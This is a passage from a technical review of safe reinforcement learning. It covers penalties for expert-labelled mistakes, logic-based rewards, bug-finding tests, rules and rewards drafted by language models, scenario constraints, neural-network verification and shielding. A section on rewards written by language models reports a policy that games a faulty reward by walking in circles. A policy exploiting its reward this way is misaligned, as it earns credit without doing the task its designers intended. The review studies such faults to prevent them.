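In all three tasks, there were fewer bad actions when α was smaller. Aurora still made about 40% of its original mistakes, which Carmel and Katz attribute to how common the fault was in the original policy. The 11% figure also understates the extra time for the traffic lights, because policies with a strong penalty needed 30 to 40 more iterations to settle, in training runs of 100 iterations.

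The higher rewards for Aurora and the traffic lights are not very surprising, because the penalties discourage decisions that already work against the original goal, such as holding back data on a good connection or giving green to an empty road. These decisions are wrong rather than risky. For a risky decision, such as taking the icy route, the penalty would have to outweigh the reward.

### Weak points in the evidence

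The labels came from conditions that Carmel and Katz wrote down, not from an expert judging each case. The Aurora tree reached over 99.5% accuracy, and one of its main branches checks whether several readings are below 1.195 and an average is below 1.2, so the tree recovered the threshold used to make the labels. This shows that a tree can learn a known rule from examples, but it is weak evidence that a tree can find a cause the experts did not know. A better test, which Carmel and Katz propose as future work, would be a double-blind trial in which one group labels the mistakes and another, unaware of the criteria, interprets the tree.

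They already had a rule for each fault, so they could also have used those rules directly as the penalty and compared the results with the tree's to see what the tree adds or loses. They argue that most other safety methods are hard to compare with theirs because those methods need a precise definition of the fault in advance, but they had such a definition in these tests.

They instead compared their policies with VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the original network and then uses the tree to choose actions. On traffic lights, the retrained network made fewer of the labelled mistakes than the VIPER tree and earned about the same reward. The comparison favors the retrained network, because VIPER has no information about which actions the experts consider mistakes.

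Scaling the reward also makes the penalty depend on the reward at that moment instead of the seriousness of the mistake. With α = 0.1, a bad action that earns 10 loses 9, one that earns 0.1 loses 0.09, and one that earns 0 loses nothing. For the two delivery routes, a crash earns 0, so scaling the reward for crashes would have no effect. Scaling the reward for every icy trip by 0.8 would work, because it lowers the average from 9.5 to 7.6, below the safe route's 8. Subtracting a fixed amount avoids the problem with rewards near zero. Carmel and Katz call their choice of formula arbitrary and suggest potential-based shaping as an alternative, but shaping could not remove a fault that the original reward favours.

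With three to five models per setting, small differences may be due to chance. This may explain why, in Snake, the penalty reduced the reward by about 1.5% in the main test, but the policies retrained with α = 0.1 earned slightly more than the original ones in the comparison with VIPER. The large falls in bad actions are harder to explain by chance, especially because they grew steadily with the strength of the penalty.

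The tests also counted only the fault that the penalty targeted. Aurora sometimes makes the opposite mistake and speeds up when the network is already congested. A penalty for slowing down might make this more common, though a large increase would probably show up in the overall reward.

### Rewarding actions that obey a logical rule

If experts can state a rule, they don't need to label examples. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, write rules in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about all objects of a kind. For example, a robot must keep at least a distance b from every hazard:

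for every hazard i: ‖s − hazard_i‖ ≥ b

A second network predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. The policy receives an extra reward of 1 if the predicted state obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The robot carries out the action either way, so the extra reward influences what the policy learns but doesn't block actions that break the rule. If the second network wrongly predicts a safe state, a dangerous action earns the extra reward.

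Barez and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach positions, press buttons or push objects among hazards. The table below gives the average results over all tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, and their Lagrangian versions add the self-adjusting penalty for exceeding a cost limit. Return is scaled so that the highest is 1, and rule satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

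| Method | Return | Rule satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| TRPO | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| System III | 0.75 | 0.95 |

System III obeyed the rules most often and gave up less return than either Lagrangian method. However, each average rests on only three training runs per task, and the results for PPO with the Lagrangian penalty are inconsistent. Its reported averages, 0.15 for return and 0.83 for rule satisfaction, fall outside the ranges of the separate results for each robot, which are 0.21 to 0.88 and 0.59 to 0.73. System III still does better on average in the separate results.

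A larger limitation is that Barez and colleagues ignored the original task reward in Safety Gym and trained the policy only on whether it obeyed the rule. The rule therefore also had to describe the task, for instance by limiting the distance to the goal button in the button task. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from a well-written rule, but not how to balance a safety rule against a separate reward that conflicts with it. They also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, where they kept the task reward and found that a simple rule about position and angle sped up learning.

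### Finding mistakes by automated testing

Experts may not know where a policy fails. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, search for failures automatically by comparing pairs of starting states, one easier than the other. A state is easier if any solution to the harder state also works from it, for example because an obstacle has been removed. A good policy should do at least as well from the easier state. The test runs the policy several times from both states and counts a bug if the easier one gives a lower reward every time.

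Before training, the program generates 500 or 1,000 such pairs. It tests the policy on them after every 2% of training and adds the bugs it finds to a collection. Some training runs then start from a state in this collection instead of a normal one. A state that fails several tests appears several times, so training returns to it more often. The probability of starting from a bug is

p = k(1 − Δ)

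where Δ measures how much the reward has recently varied from run to run, and k was 0.5 in five of the six tasks. If Δ is 0.2, for example, 40% of runs start from a bug. When rewards fluctuate more, the program returns to normal starting states more often.

Eniser and colleagues trained policies five times with this method and five times without it on each of six tasks, and compared policies with similar rewards. Policies trained with the method had clearly fewer bugs in Lunar Lander and a highway driving task, and slightly fewer in two grid games. Results were mixed for a two-legged walker and a driving task at an intersection, where one group of policies had more bugs than under standard training. High-reward policies also became somewhat less common overall. Eniser and colleagues suggest that on hard tasks, training on bugs can make a policy forget how to handle normal starting states,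 so it goes back and forth without improving.

The bug counts come from the same pool of pairs that supplied the restarts, so a policy could have learned to handle those particular states without becoming more reliable elsewhere. Ruling this out would require a fresh pool.

This approach requires less from experts than labelling thousands of actions, since they only have to define what makes a state easier. But it leaves the reward unchanged, and a mistake can be detected only if it lowers that reward. It would not detect a Turtlebot passing very close to an obstacle, because the robot's reward does not penalise this. Penalties can add what the reward leaves out, while restarts give the policy more practice in situations where the reward is already correct. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, go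 further by searching for safe ways through the situations in which a policy fails and using these as demonstrations to repair it.

### Rules translated by language models

Since 2025, many researchers have tried using language models to write formal rules so that experts don't have to. The expert describes in ordinary language what to avoid, and the model turns this into a logical formula or program code, which can look correct but not match what the expert meant.

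*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) gives an example with the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". The model's formula required the robot to take the picture at some point and to be at monument 3 at all times, so a robot that started anywhere else would break the rule immediately. The correct formula, which differs by the position of one bracket, requires the robot to stay there only from the moment it takes the picture.

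*LTLGuard* (2026) measured such errors for four small open models. Without extra help, the best of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote a valid formula in 95.7% of cases but one with the right meaning in only 68.5%. For the weakest model, the figures were 10.0% and 7.1%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a wider gap for planning problems. Models produced valid files in 96.1% of cases on one benchmark, but GPT-4o captured the intended problem in only 24.8% and the best specially trained model in 34.2%. The survey warns that a checker can then find no violation in an unsafe plan because it is checking the wrong rule.

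These models are small or older, and a short rule is easier to draft. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a language model drafted a rule from one sentence of guidance in five runs. Three drafts passed all six hidden test cases on the first try, and the other two passed after the model repaired a syntax error. Reviewing a large set of rules was harder. When one of 64 rules could never take effect, language models noticed it in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases, while an ordinary program found every such fault.

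### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for nine grid games and trained ten policies per game. The extra rewards raised the average success rate from 2.3% to 58.3% in a game where the policy must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. But they lowered success in three of the nine games, including one with lava to avoid, where it fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. Rewards written by people also lowered success in two of the games, though only slightly in the lava game.

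One of the faulty reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The policy learned to collect this reward by walking in circles, much like the simulated cyclist, and succeeded in only about 5% of runs. Other reward functions used the wrong numbers for the game's actions. In a test with five reward functions and five training runs for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on the key-and-door game. Retraining with the same faulty function would therefore have helped very little.

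Wang and colleagues then trained a policy briefly on each draft and gave the language model the results, along with a description of common faults. After up to three rounds, the success rate in the key-and-door game reached 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a reward written by people. The automatic diagnosis reported reward hacking whenever reward was high and success was low. The simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so it wrongly reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response.

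Better instructions and newer models reduced the need for repair. Given a complete description of the game, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% on the key-and-door game and 84.2% on a harder one at the first attempt, compared with 79.2% and 52.1% for Haiku. After feedback, Opus reached 99.9% on both. With ten runs per combination, none of the gains from feedback was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive.

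These games mostly test whether a policy completes its task, and results for safety are less encouraging. *DriveVLM-RL*, a 2026 paper on simulated driving, reports collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930 for two methods that train on reward code from language models. The paper proposes a competing method, so its authors had less reason to make these two perform well. On medical tasks, *medR* (2026) also found that reward code from several language models performed consistently worse than its own more structured approach.

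### Checking a written penalty against records

A small set of known mistakes can help test a penalty before training. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses policies that have to learn from records containing no accidents. A language model reads a description of the danger and writes a function that marks states as safe or unsafe. The method also learns to predict what follows each action, and uses the function to identify simulated futures that end in unsafe states.

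Before training, Xue and colleagues check the function against 100 unsafe examples and a set of safe records. It should flag all of the unsafe examples and, to leave a safety margin, between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it fails either check, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, the first function flagged any speed above 95% of the limit. This was stricter than the written rule, but it missed 2 of the 100 unsafe examples, because speed was recorded only at the end of each step and the robot could have moved faster during the step. A threshold of 90% still missed one, so the language model lowered it to 85%. An expert reading only the code might not have noticed this problem.

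Across 17 simulated tasks, with three training runs each, the average cost without these checks was 1.45, where 1 is the limit, and 8 tasks stayed within it. With up to ten rounds of checks, the average cost fell to 0.60 and 15 tasks stayed within the limit, while the average reward barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.14. The same learning algorithm without the written function or the simulated futures had an average cost of 10.70 and met the limit on none of the tasks, but it earned a reward of 0.50, so much of the improvement in safety came with a large drop in reward.

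## Written rules in training, checked by formal verification

Some expert rules are precise enough for a program to check at every step. Engineers can count how often a policy breaks such a rule during training, then use a verifier to check whether the finished network could ever break it. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) did both with the Turtlebot in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*. Their ordinary policies usually reached the target but wasted time and energy, partly by turning left and right on the spot.

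### Writing a rule as a scenario

Corsi and colleagues wrote their rules in scenario-based programming, a style in which each small program, called a scenario, describes one thing the system should or should not do. All the scenarios run side by side. At each step, a scenario can treat an event such as "turn left" in three ways:

- It can request the event, which makes it a candidate for the next step.
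- It can wait for the event, which means the scenario moves on when the event occurs.
- It can block the event, which forbids it for the time being.

The system then picks an event that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. For example, one scenario for a water tank requests hot water three times whenever the level is low, and another requests cold water three times. With only these two scenarios, the system might add all the hot water first. An engineer who wants a steadier temperature can add a third scenario that blocks hot and cold water in turn, without changing the other two. Experts can therefore write each rule separately and add new ones later.

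The rule against back-and-forth turning takes fewer than 20 lines of Python. It requests nothing and waits for all three of the robot's actions. It blocks a right turn after a left turn and a left turn after a right turn, and it lifts all blocks after a forward move.

When the policy chooses a blocked action during training, the robot still carries it out, and the block only marks it as a violation. A shield would prevent the action.

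The scenario lifts its blocks only when the robot moves forward, so a left turn followed by a right turn leaves both directions blocked. A left turn followed by four right turns therefore counts as four violations, although the robot reversed direction only once.

Corsi and colleagues added two more rules. One discourages turning more than 180 degrees in the same direction, because a shorter turn the other way would give the same result. The other blocks all turns when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

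### A fixed penalty for each violation

An earlier version of the method took violations directly off the reward. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the formula

R = αR̃ − Δ if a scenario blocks the action, and R = R̃ otherwise

where R̃ is the ordinary reward, Δ is a fixed penalty and α can shrink or cancel the ordinary reward.

They tested it on Aurora, the internet traffic controller. A controller that keeps raising its sending rate can crowd out other senders on the same connection, so their rule penalised three or more increases in a row. Each violation gave a reward of −4.5, whatever the ordinary reward would have been.

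The share of steps with a violation fell from 9–11% to about 0.34%, and the overall reward ended up similar. But training took about 40,000 rounds instead of 3,000. The experiment compared only one agent of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference in training time.

Yerushalmi and colleagues had to find the size of the penalty by trial and error. With penalties below 2, the agent did not learn the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted its main task. Each additional rule may require engineers to adjust the penalties again.

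### Counting violations as a cost

Corsi and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with a limit on how often the policy may break each rule. The total cost J_k is the number of times the policy breaks rule k in an episode. Each rule has its own limit d_k and multiplier λ_k, the self-adjusting penalty that rises when J_k exceeds d_k.

The multipliers can grow quickly at the start of training, before the robot has learned to reach the target. The policy may then learn only to avoid violations. For example, a robot can obey the rule against back-and-forth turning by never turning. Corsi and colleagues made three changes to prevent this.

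The first change keeps the reward at least as important as all the rules together. The policy maximises

αJ_R − Σλ_k J_k, with α + Σλ_k = 1 and Σλ_k ≤ ½

For example, if the multipliers reach 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, their sum is 1.2. Dividing each by 2.4 gives about 0.25, 0.08 and 0.17, which add up to one half. The reward gets the other half.

The other two changes slow the multipliers down. The multipliers start at zero, and their learning rate is a tenth of the policy's. The algorithm also updates them only while the robot's success rate over the last 100 episodes is above 60%.

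Bounding the multipliers can make penalties too small. Since λ_k is never larger than α, the penalty for a violation can never exceed one unit of ordinary reward. This is enough to deter a needless turn, which gains the robot nothing. But the delivery vehicle in the two-route example prefers the safe route only if the penalty is more than 30 per crash. With a cost of 1 per crash, the bounded multiplier could never get that high, so the vehicle would always take the icy route. An engineer would have to notice this and give each crash a higher cost.

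### Results for the robot

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 100 policies with each algorithm. The baseline, PPO with the ordinary reward, levelled off at a success rate of about 87%. Policies trained with the rules reached about 95%, whether they used only the back-and-forth rule or all three.

In the baseline, the robot turned back and forth about 13 times per episode, turned too far about 3 times and turned when the path was clear about 17 times. All three behaviours almost disappeared in policies trained with the rules. In tests, a physical Turtlebot behaved similarly to the simulated one.

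Like the penalties of Carmel and Katz, these rules discourage decisions that already work against the task, so the higher success rate is plausible. Corsi and colleagues mention that training with the ordinary reward could produce policies that succeeded about 95% of the time. The rules may therefore have made good policies more common without improving the best ones.

They also compared their method with the standard Lagrangian version of PPO, which reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate. This suggests that the changes to the multipliers helped, although the comparison does not separate the effect of each change.

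The comparison with fixed penalties is less convincing because Corsi and colleagues used a penalty of 1.0 to compare success rates and 0.05 to compare violations. A large penalty is more likely to reduce success, and a small one to leave violations. A penalty between the two might have done well on both measures.

### How a verifier checks a rule

To check a rule by formal verification, engineers give a verifier the network, a range of inputs and the negation of the rule. If the verifier finds an input in that range for which the network breaks the rule, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network follows the rule for every input in the range.

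A toy network with a single input shows how this works. Let x be the distance in metres to an obstacle straight ahead, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(10x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 10x) − 0.8

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The robot moves forward if y is above 0 and turns otherwise. Under the expert's rule, the robot must never move forward when the obstacle is within 20 centimetres. The query is therefore whether any x between 0 and 0.2 makes y positive.

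Tests at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres give y values of −0.3, −0.8 and −0.3, so the robot turns each time and appears to obey the rule. The verifier instead checks the cases in which each ReLU is on or off. When x is at least 0.1, the second ReLU gives 0 and y equals 10x − 1.8, which is positive above 0.18. A distance of 19 centimetres is therefore a counterexample.

Now suppose the last number in the formula is −1.5 instead of −0.8. In the first case, y is positive only if x is above 0.25. In the other case, when x is below 0.1, y equals −10x − 0.5, which is positive only if x is below −0.05. These values of x are all outside the range, so the verifier has proved that the robot obeys the rule at every distance up to 20 centimetres.

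The number of possible cases doubles with each ReLU. The network of Corsi and colleagues has 64, which allows about 18 quintillion combinations. Verifiers calculate bounds to avoid checking each one. In the second toy network, each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1.5 and 0.5. These bounds are too loose to prove the rule. But if the verifier splits the range at 10 centimetres, one ReLU is always 0 in each half, so y is at most −0.5. Modern tools repeat this bounding and splitting, but the work can still grow exponentially in the worst case, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026).

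Checking a rule about several steps requires several linked copies of the network. Amir and colleagues could link them because the Turtlebot's lasers are 30 degrees apart and each turn is also 30 degrees. After a right turn, six of the seven readings move over by one place and only one is new. If the robot turns left and then right, it gets the original readings again. Their policies always choose the same action for the same input, so the robot will repeat the two turns forever. Checking for this loop takes two copies of the network, and checking for a full circle takes twelve.

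A quicker alternative is to search for inputs that cause violations by following the network's gradient, which shows how small changes to the input affect the output. In the collision checks of Amir and colleagues, this search found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. The search also cannot prove that a policy has no violations.

### What the verifier found

Corsi and colleagues checked 60 baseline networks and 60 trained with all three rules. All 120 had a success rate of at least 85%. Each check had a 36-hour time limit.

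| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to obey | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turning | Baseline | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turning beyond 180 degrees | Baseline | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | Baseline | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

The verifier could not prove that any baseline network obeyed any of the rules, but it proved compliance in 113 of 180 checks on the networks trained with rules. This is strong evidence that the training changed how the networks respond across the whole input range, including situations that rarely occurred in the simulator.

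But 22 of these 60 networks can still turn back and forth, even though this behaviour had almost disappeared in simulation. As in the collision checks of Amir and colleagues, one rare bad input is enough for a network to fail. All 60 baseline networks also failed, so the check alone cannot distinguish a network that turns back and forth 13 times per episode from one that almost never does.

Corsi and colleagues checked each rule separately, so the table does not show how many networks obey all three. Based on the totals, between 0 and 34 networks have proofs for every rule. Many of the networks whose checks ran out of time may also obey the rule being checked, because a verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample but has to cover the entire range to complete a proof.

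The rules also limit what these proofs mean for safety. All three mainly address wasteful movement, and none forbids driving into an obstacle, so a network could pass every check and still crash. The table does not support Corsi and colleagues' claim that verification proved their method generates safe agents for any environment, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

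Preventing collisions would be a harder test of the method because a rule against passing close to obstacles would compete with the reward for short routes.

The strict wording of the rules can also cause problems. For example, if a left turn reveals a wall that was outside the robot's view, turning back may be the best choice. The cost used in training still allows this, but a verifier would count it as a violation. Some of the 22 failures might therefore be reasonable decisions, although Corsi and colleagues do not examine this.

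### Larger networks and longer runs

The robot's network has only about 1,500 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Current verifiers can handle much larger networks if the question is narrow enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on networks ranging from an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million.

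For VGGNet-16, verification checks whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can change its label. A rule for a robot has to hold over a wide range of situations, which can be much harder to prove even for a smaller network. The type of network also affects how hard verification is. The competition also includes vision transformers, a common type of image network, but their designers reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that many tools can handle only fairly shallow networks of a simple type and still cannot verify large modern robot policies.

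Rounding causes a further problem. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round at every step, which can change whether the network obeys a rule for inputs very close to breaking it. In earlier competitions, a proof and a counterexample for the same question could in principle both count as correct, because the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly. The 2026 competition requires the input to meet the limits exactly and uses one fixed program to calculate the output. Ladner and colleagues point out that borderline cases may still give different results on other software. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter rule than they need.

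Long runs are harder to verify than single decisions. Marzari and colleagues describe one-step checks as the most mature kind, but a policy can pass such a check at every step and still build up small errors that lead to an accident. To rule this out, a verifier needs a model of how the robot moves. Some tools enclose all the positions the robot could reach after one step in a box, then calculate each later box from the one before it. Each box usually includes some positions that the robot cannot reach. This excess accumulates, and after many steps the box may overlap an obstacle that the robot would never hit.

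Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduced this error by analysing the network and the equations of motion together over many steps. They used 12 standard tasks with up to 50 steps each, including cruise control and aircraft control. The required property was true in eight tasks, and their tool proved it in six. On a simple vehicle task, it took 79 seconds, while a similar older tool took more than an hour. The other two of these eight tasks involved a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, and none of the tools in the comparison solved either.

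### Policies that use a camera

An expert can easily write a rule about the distance to an obstacle, but not about the thousands of pixels that show it. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the vehicle's position and speed. The verifier can then start from a range of positions and calculate which images the policy might receive and where the vehicle could go next.

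The choice of image generator affects what a proof covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces a single image for each state, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out changes in light or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds a generator with extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so the verifier can cover every image the generator produces within a stated range of conditions.

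They tested their approach on a simulated car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether each one was safe. A cell counts as safe only if the car stops in time from every state in it and for every image the generator can produce.

| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
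|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier greyscale generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier greyscale generator | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

With the greyscale generator, the new method left no cells undecided. The researchers had not yet analysed most of the undecided cells in the colour version. The car may start so close and so fast that no controller could stop it, so a failure does not always mean the policy made a bad decision. One failing state is also enough to mark a whole cell unsafe.

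The more accurate vision network was harder to verify. Within about 10 GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe for a simple vision network, but only 10 for a larger one that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network's average error in judging distance was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simple network. Engineers may therefore have to choose between more accurate vision and a policy they can verify.

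All these proofs apply only to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on frames from a simulator, and no theorem connects the generated images to those of a real camera. If the generator never produces an image of low sun on a wet road, for example, the proof does not cover those conditions.

Engineers can reduce the amount of calculation by proving safety for a random sample of starting states. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, verify each sampled state for all the images their generator can produce. If V of N sampled states pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

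V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

If all 2,000 samples pass and δ is 5%, at least 97% of starting states are safe. The bound assumes that the vehicle starts from the same mix of states in use as in the sample. It also allows up to 3% of starting states to be unsafe, which may be too many for a car.

Ma and colleagues also use the verifier during training, to calculate how far the vehicle could drift from the centre of its lane. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to reduce this distance. States that are hard to verify appear more often in the training data, and the number of steps to verify grows as training proceeds. Ma and colleagues thus apply the written rule, "stay in the lane", to the worst case the verifier calculates, whereas Corsi and colleagues counted only the violations that occurred.

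In simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated driving and tests with a small physical car, the resulting policies had clearly higher safety bounds than three competing methods and earned similar rewards. However, the images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, the researchers adapted their image generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs from one miniature city. The guarantee assumes that the generator can closely reproduce every image the camera might record, and these photographs cannot show that it can.

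## Simulator experiments that block or replace unsafe actions

As the icy route example showed, a policy trained with a shield may act unsafely if engineers later remove the shield. In experiments that removed it, some policies did worse than policies that never had a shield, while others kept much of the benefit.

### Three ways to change an unsafe action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three methods on a simulated quadrotor that must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances:

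- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which the program either draws at random or takes from a backup controller.
- Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.
- Masking limits the policy to safe actions before it chooses.

Suppose motor power can range from 0 to 10, but only values from 4 to 6 are currently safe. If the policy proposes 9, random replacement gives some value between 4 and 6, and projection gives 6. For actions that vary continuously, Krasowski and colleagues implemented masking by rescaling the full range to fit the safe one, so 9 becomes 5.8. This also changes actions that were already safe, such as 4, which becomes 4.8.

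The methods also change how the policy explores. If an untrained policy proposes values evenly between 0 and 10, projection produces exactly 4 on 40% of steps and exactly 6 on another 40%, so the algorithm gets little experience of the values in between. Krasowski and colleagues also found that acting at the edge of the safe range often left a much smaller safe range at the next step. Small numerical errors sometimes prevented the program from finding a projection.

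All three methods kept the quadrotor within its safety limits. Random replacement earned the most reward on average across five training algorithms, with ten runs each, but the order varied between algorithms. Masking did best in the final tests with TD3, scoring −0.16, compared with −0.19 for replacement and −0.25 for projection (values closer to zero are better). Projection did best with the continuous version of PPO. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions partly because it is easy to program. They find masking equally easy to program when the policy chooses from a short list of actions.

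### What the algorithm records when an action changes

If the policy proposes 9 and the quadrotor carries out 5, the training algorithm can record this in four ways:

- the proposed 9 with the reward that 5 earned, as if nothing had changed
- the proposed 9 with that reward minus a penalty
- the substituted 5 with its reward
- both the proposed 9 with a penalty and the substituted 5 without one

The table shows results for random replacement with two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. The intervention rate is the share of steps in tests after training on which the safety mechanism changed the action.

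| Recorded in training | Reward, continuous | Interventions, continuous | Reward, fixed list | Interventions, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, no penalty | −0.39 | 23% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Proposed action, penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.11 | 0% |
| Substituted action | −0.43 | 86% | −0.42 | 82% |
| Both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.38 | 32% |

Recording only the substituted action gave the worst results. The algorithm then gets no evidence about the action the policy proposed, so nothing discourages the policy from proposing it again. PPO also assumes that its training data come from the current policy, which is not true of substituted actions. TD3 and SAC can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, and the recording method made little difference for them. Their intervention rates with random replacement were all between 5% and 13%.

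The penalty gave PPO its highest reward and its lowest intervention rate. It had a larger effect when a backup controller supplied the replacement action. With that controller, in the version with a fixed list of actions, the penalty reduced the intervention rate from 41% to 1%.

A low intervention rate suggests that a policy has learned the rule, but Krasowski and colleagues measured it with the safety mechanism on, which keeps the quadrotor out of states where the policy might do worse. A direct test has to turn the mechanism off. Even a 2% rate can matter, because a policy with that rate has an 87% chance of proposing at least one unsafe action in 100 steps if such proposals occur independently.

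### Removing the shield in two-player Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a version of Snake with two competing snakes. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, the shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within the next 15 steps. It blocks any corridor whose risk is above a threshold. If all of them are above it, the shield allows only the safest.

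One agent had a reward that encouraged it to take risks. It earned 10 for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways, for 270,000 steps each, and in two of these it also lost 100 for every action the shield blocked. Each policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a 1% shield, with no further learning.

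| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with 1% shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents all earned more reward than the unshielded agent during training, but won fewer games once the shield was removed. With the shield on, all four policies performed almost equally well, so an engineer who tested only the complete system would not notice that three of them depended on the shield.

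A more cautious agent, with a reward that favoured eating apples, showed a similar pattern. It had the fewest collisions in unshielded games when it was trained without a shield. Among the shielded training methods, penalties from the 1% shield led to clearly fewer collisions than the others.

If a shield only blocks bad actions, the policy can't learn from experience that they are bad. The training algorithm, a form of deep Q-learning, estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the shield always keeps the snake out of a corridor, the algorithm can't correct an estimate that overvalues entering it, and the snake may go in once the shield is removed.

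Penalties should correct such estimates, but the agents that received them still did worse than the unshielded one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield penalises choices that might cause a collision many steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what is dangerous. The shield also keeps the snake out of tight spots, so the agent may never practise escaping them. The table compares only one policy per training method, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the cautious agent's similar results make chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

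### Removing the shield in six grid tasks

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found a more lasting benefit. Their six tasks take place on small grids where the agent has incomplete information. In one, it must get through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In others, it must avoid patrolling robots or recharge before its battery runs out. The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in and blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state or a dead end.

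Carr and colleagues trained policies for 5,000 episodes with the REINFORCE algorithm. After 1,000 episodes, they switched the shield off in one version and, in another, began gradually lowering the probability of applying it to zero. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
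| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

Suddenly removing the shield led to half as many violations after training as never having one, but the agent was still far from safe. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so the 1,867 violations must have occurred in the 4,000 episodes after its removal. The agent therefore broke the rule in about 47% of those episodes. These policies also depended on their shield, at least at first.

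Gradual withdrawal worked much better. The agent occasionally experienced the results of its own unsafe choices while the shield still prevented most of them. There were few violations during training partly because the shield was still active some of the time, but there were also very few after training.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

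| | Two-player Snake | Six grid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Map, both snakes and apples | Partial view, plus a list of possible states |
| Main rewards | Each apple and the result of the game | Mostly for reaching a goal |
| Loss for failure | 100 for a defeat | 1,000 in three tasks, 10 or no explicit penalty in the others |
| Training algorithm | Deep Q-learning | REINFORCE |
| Risk the shield allows | Up to 1% or 50% per choice, or more if no choice is safer | None |
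| Training after removal begins | None | 4,000 episodes |
| Main measure | Wins in 1,000 games | Episodes with a violation |

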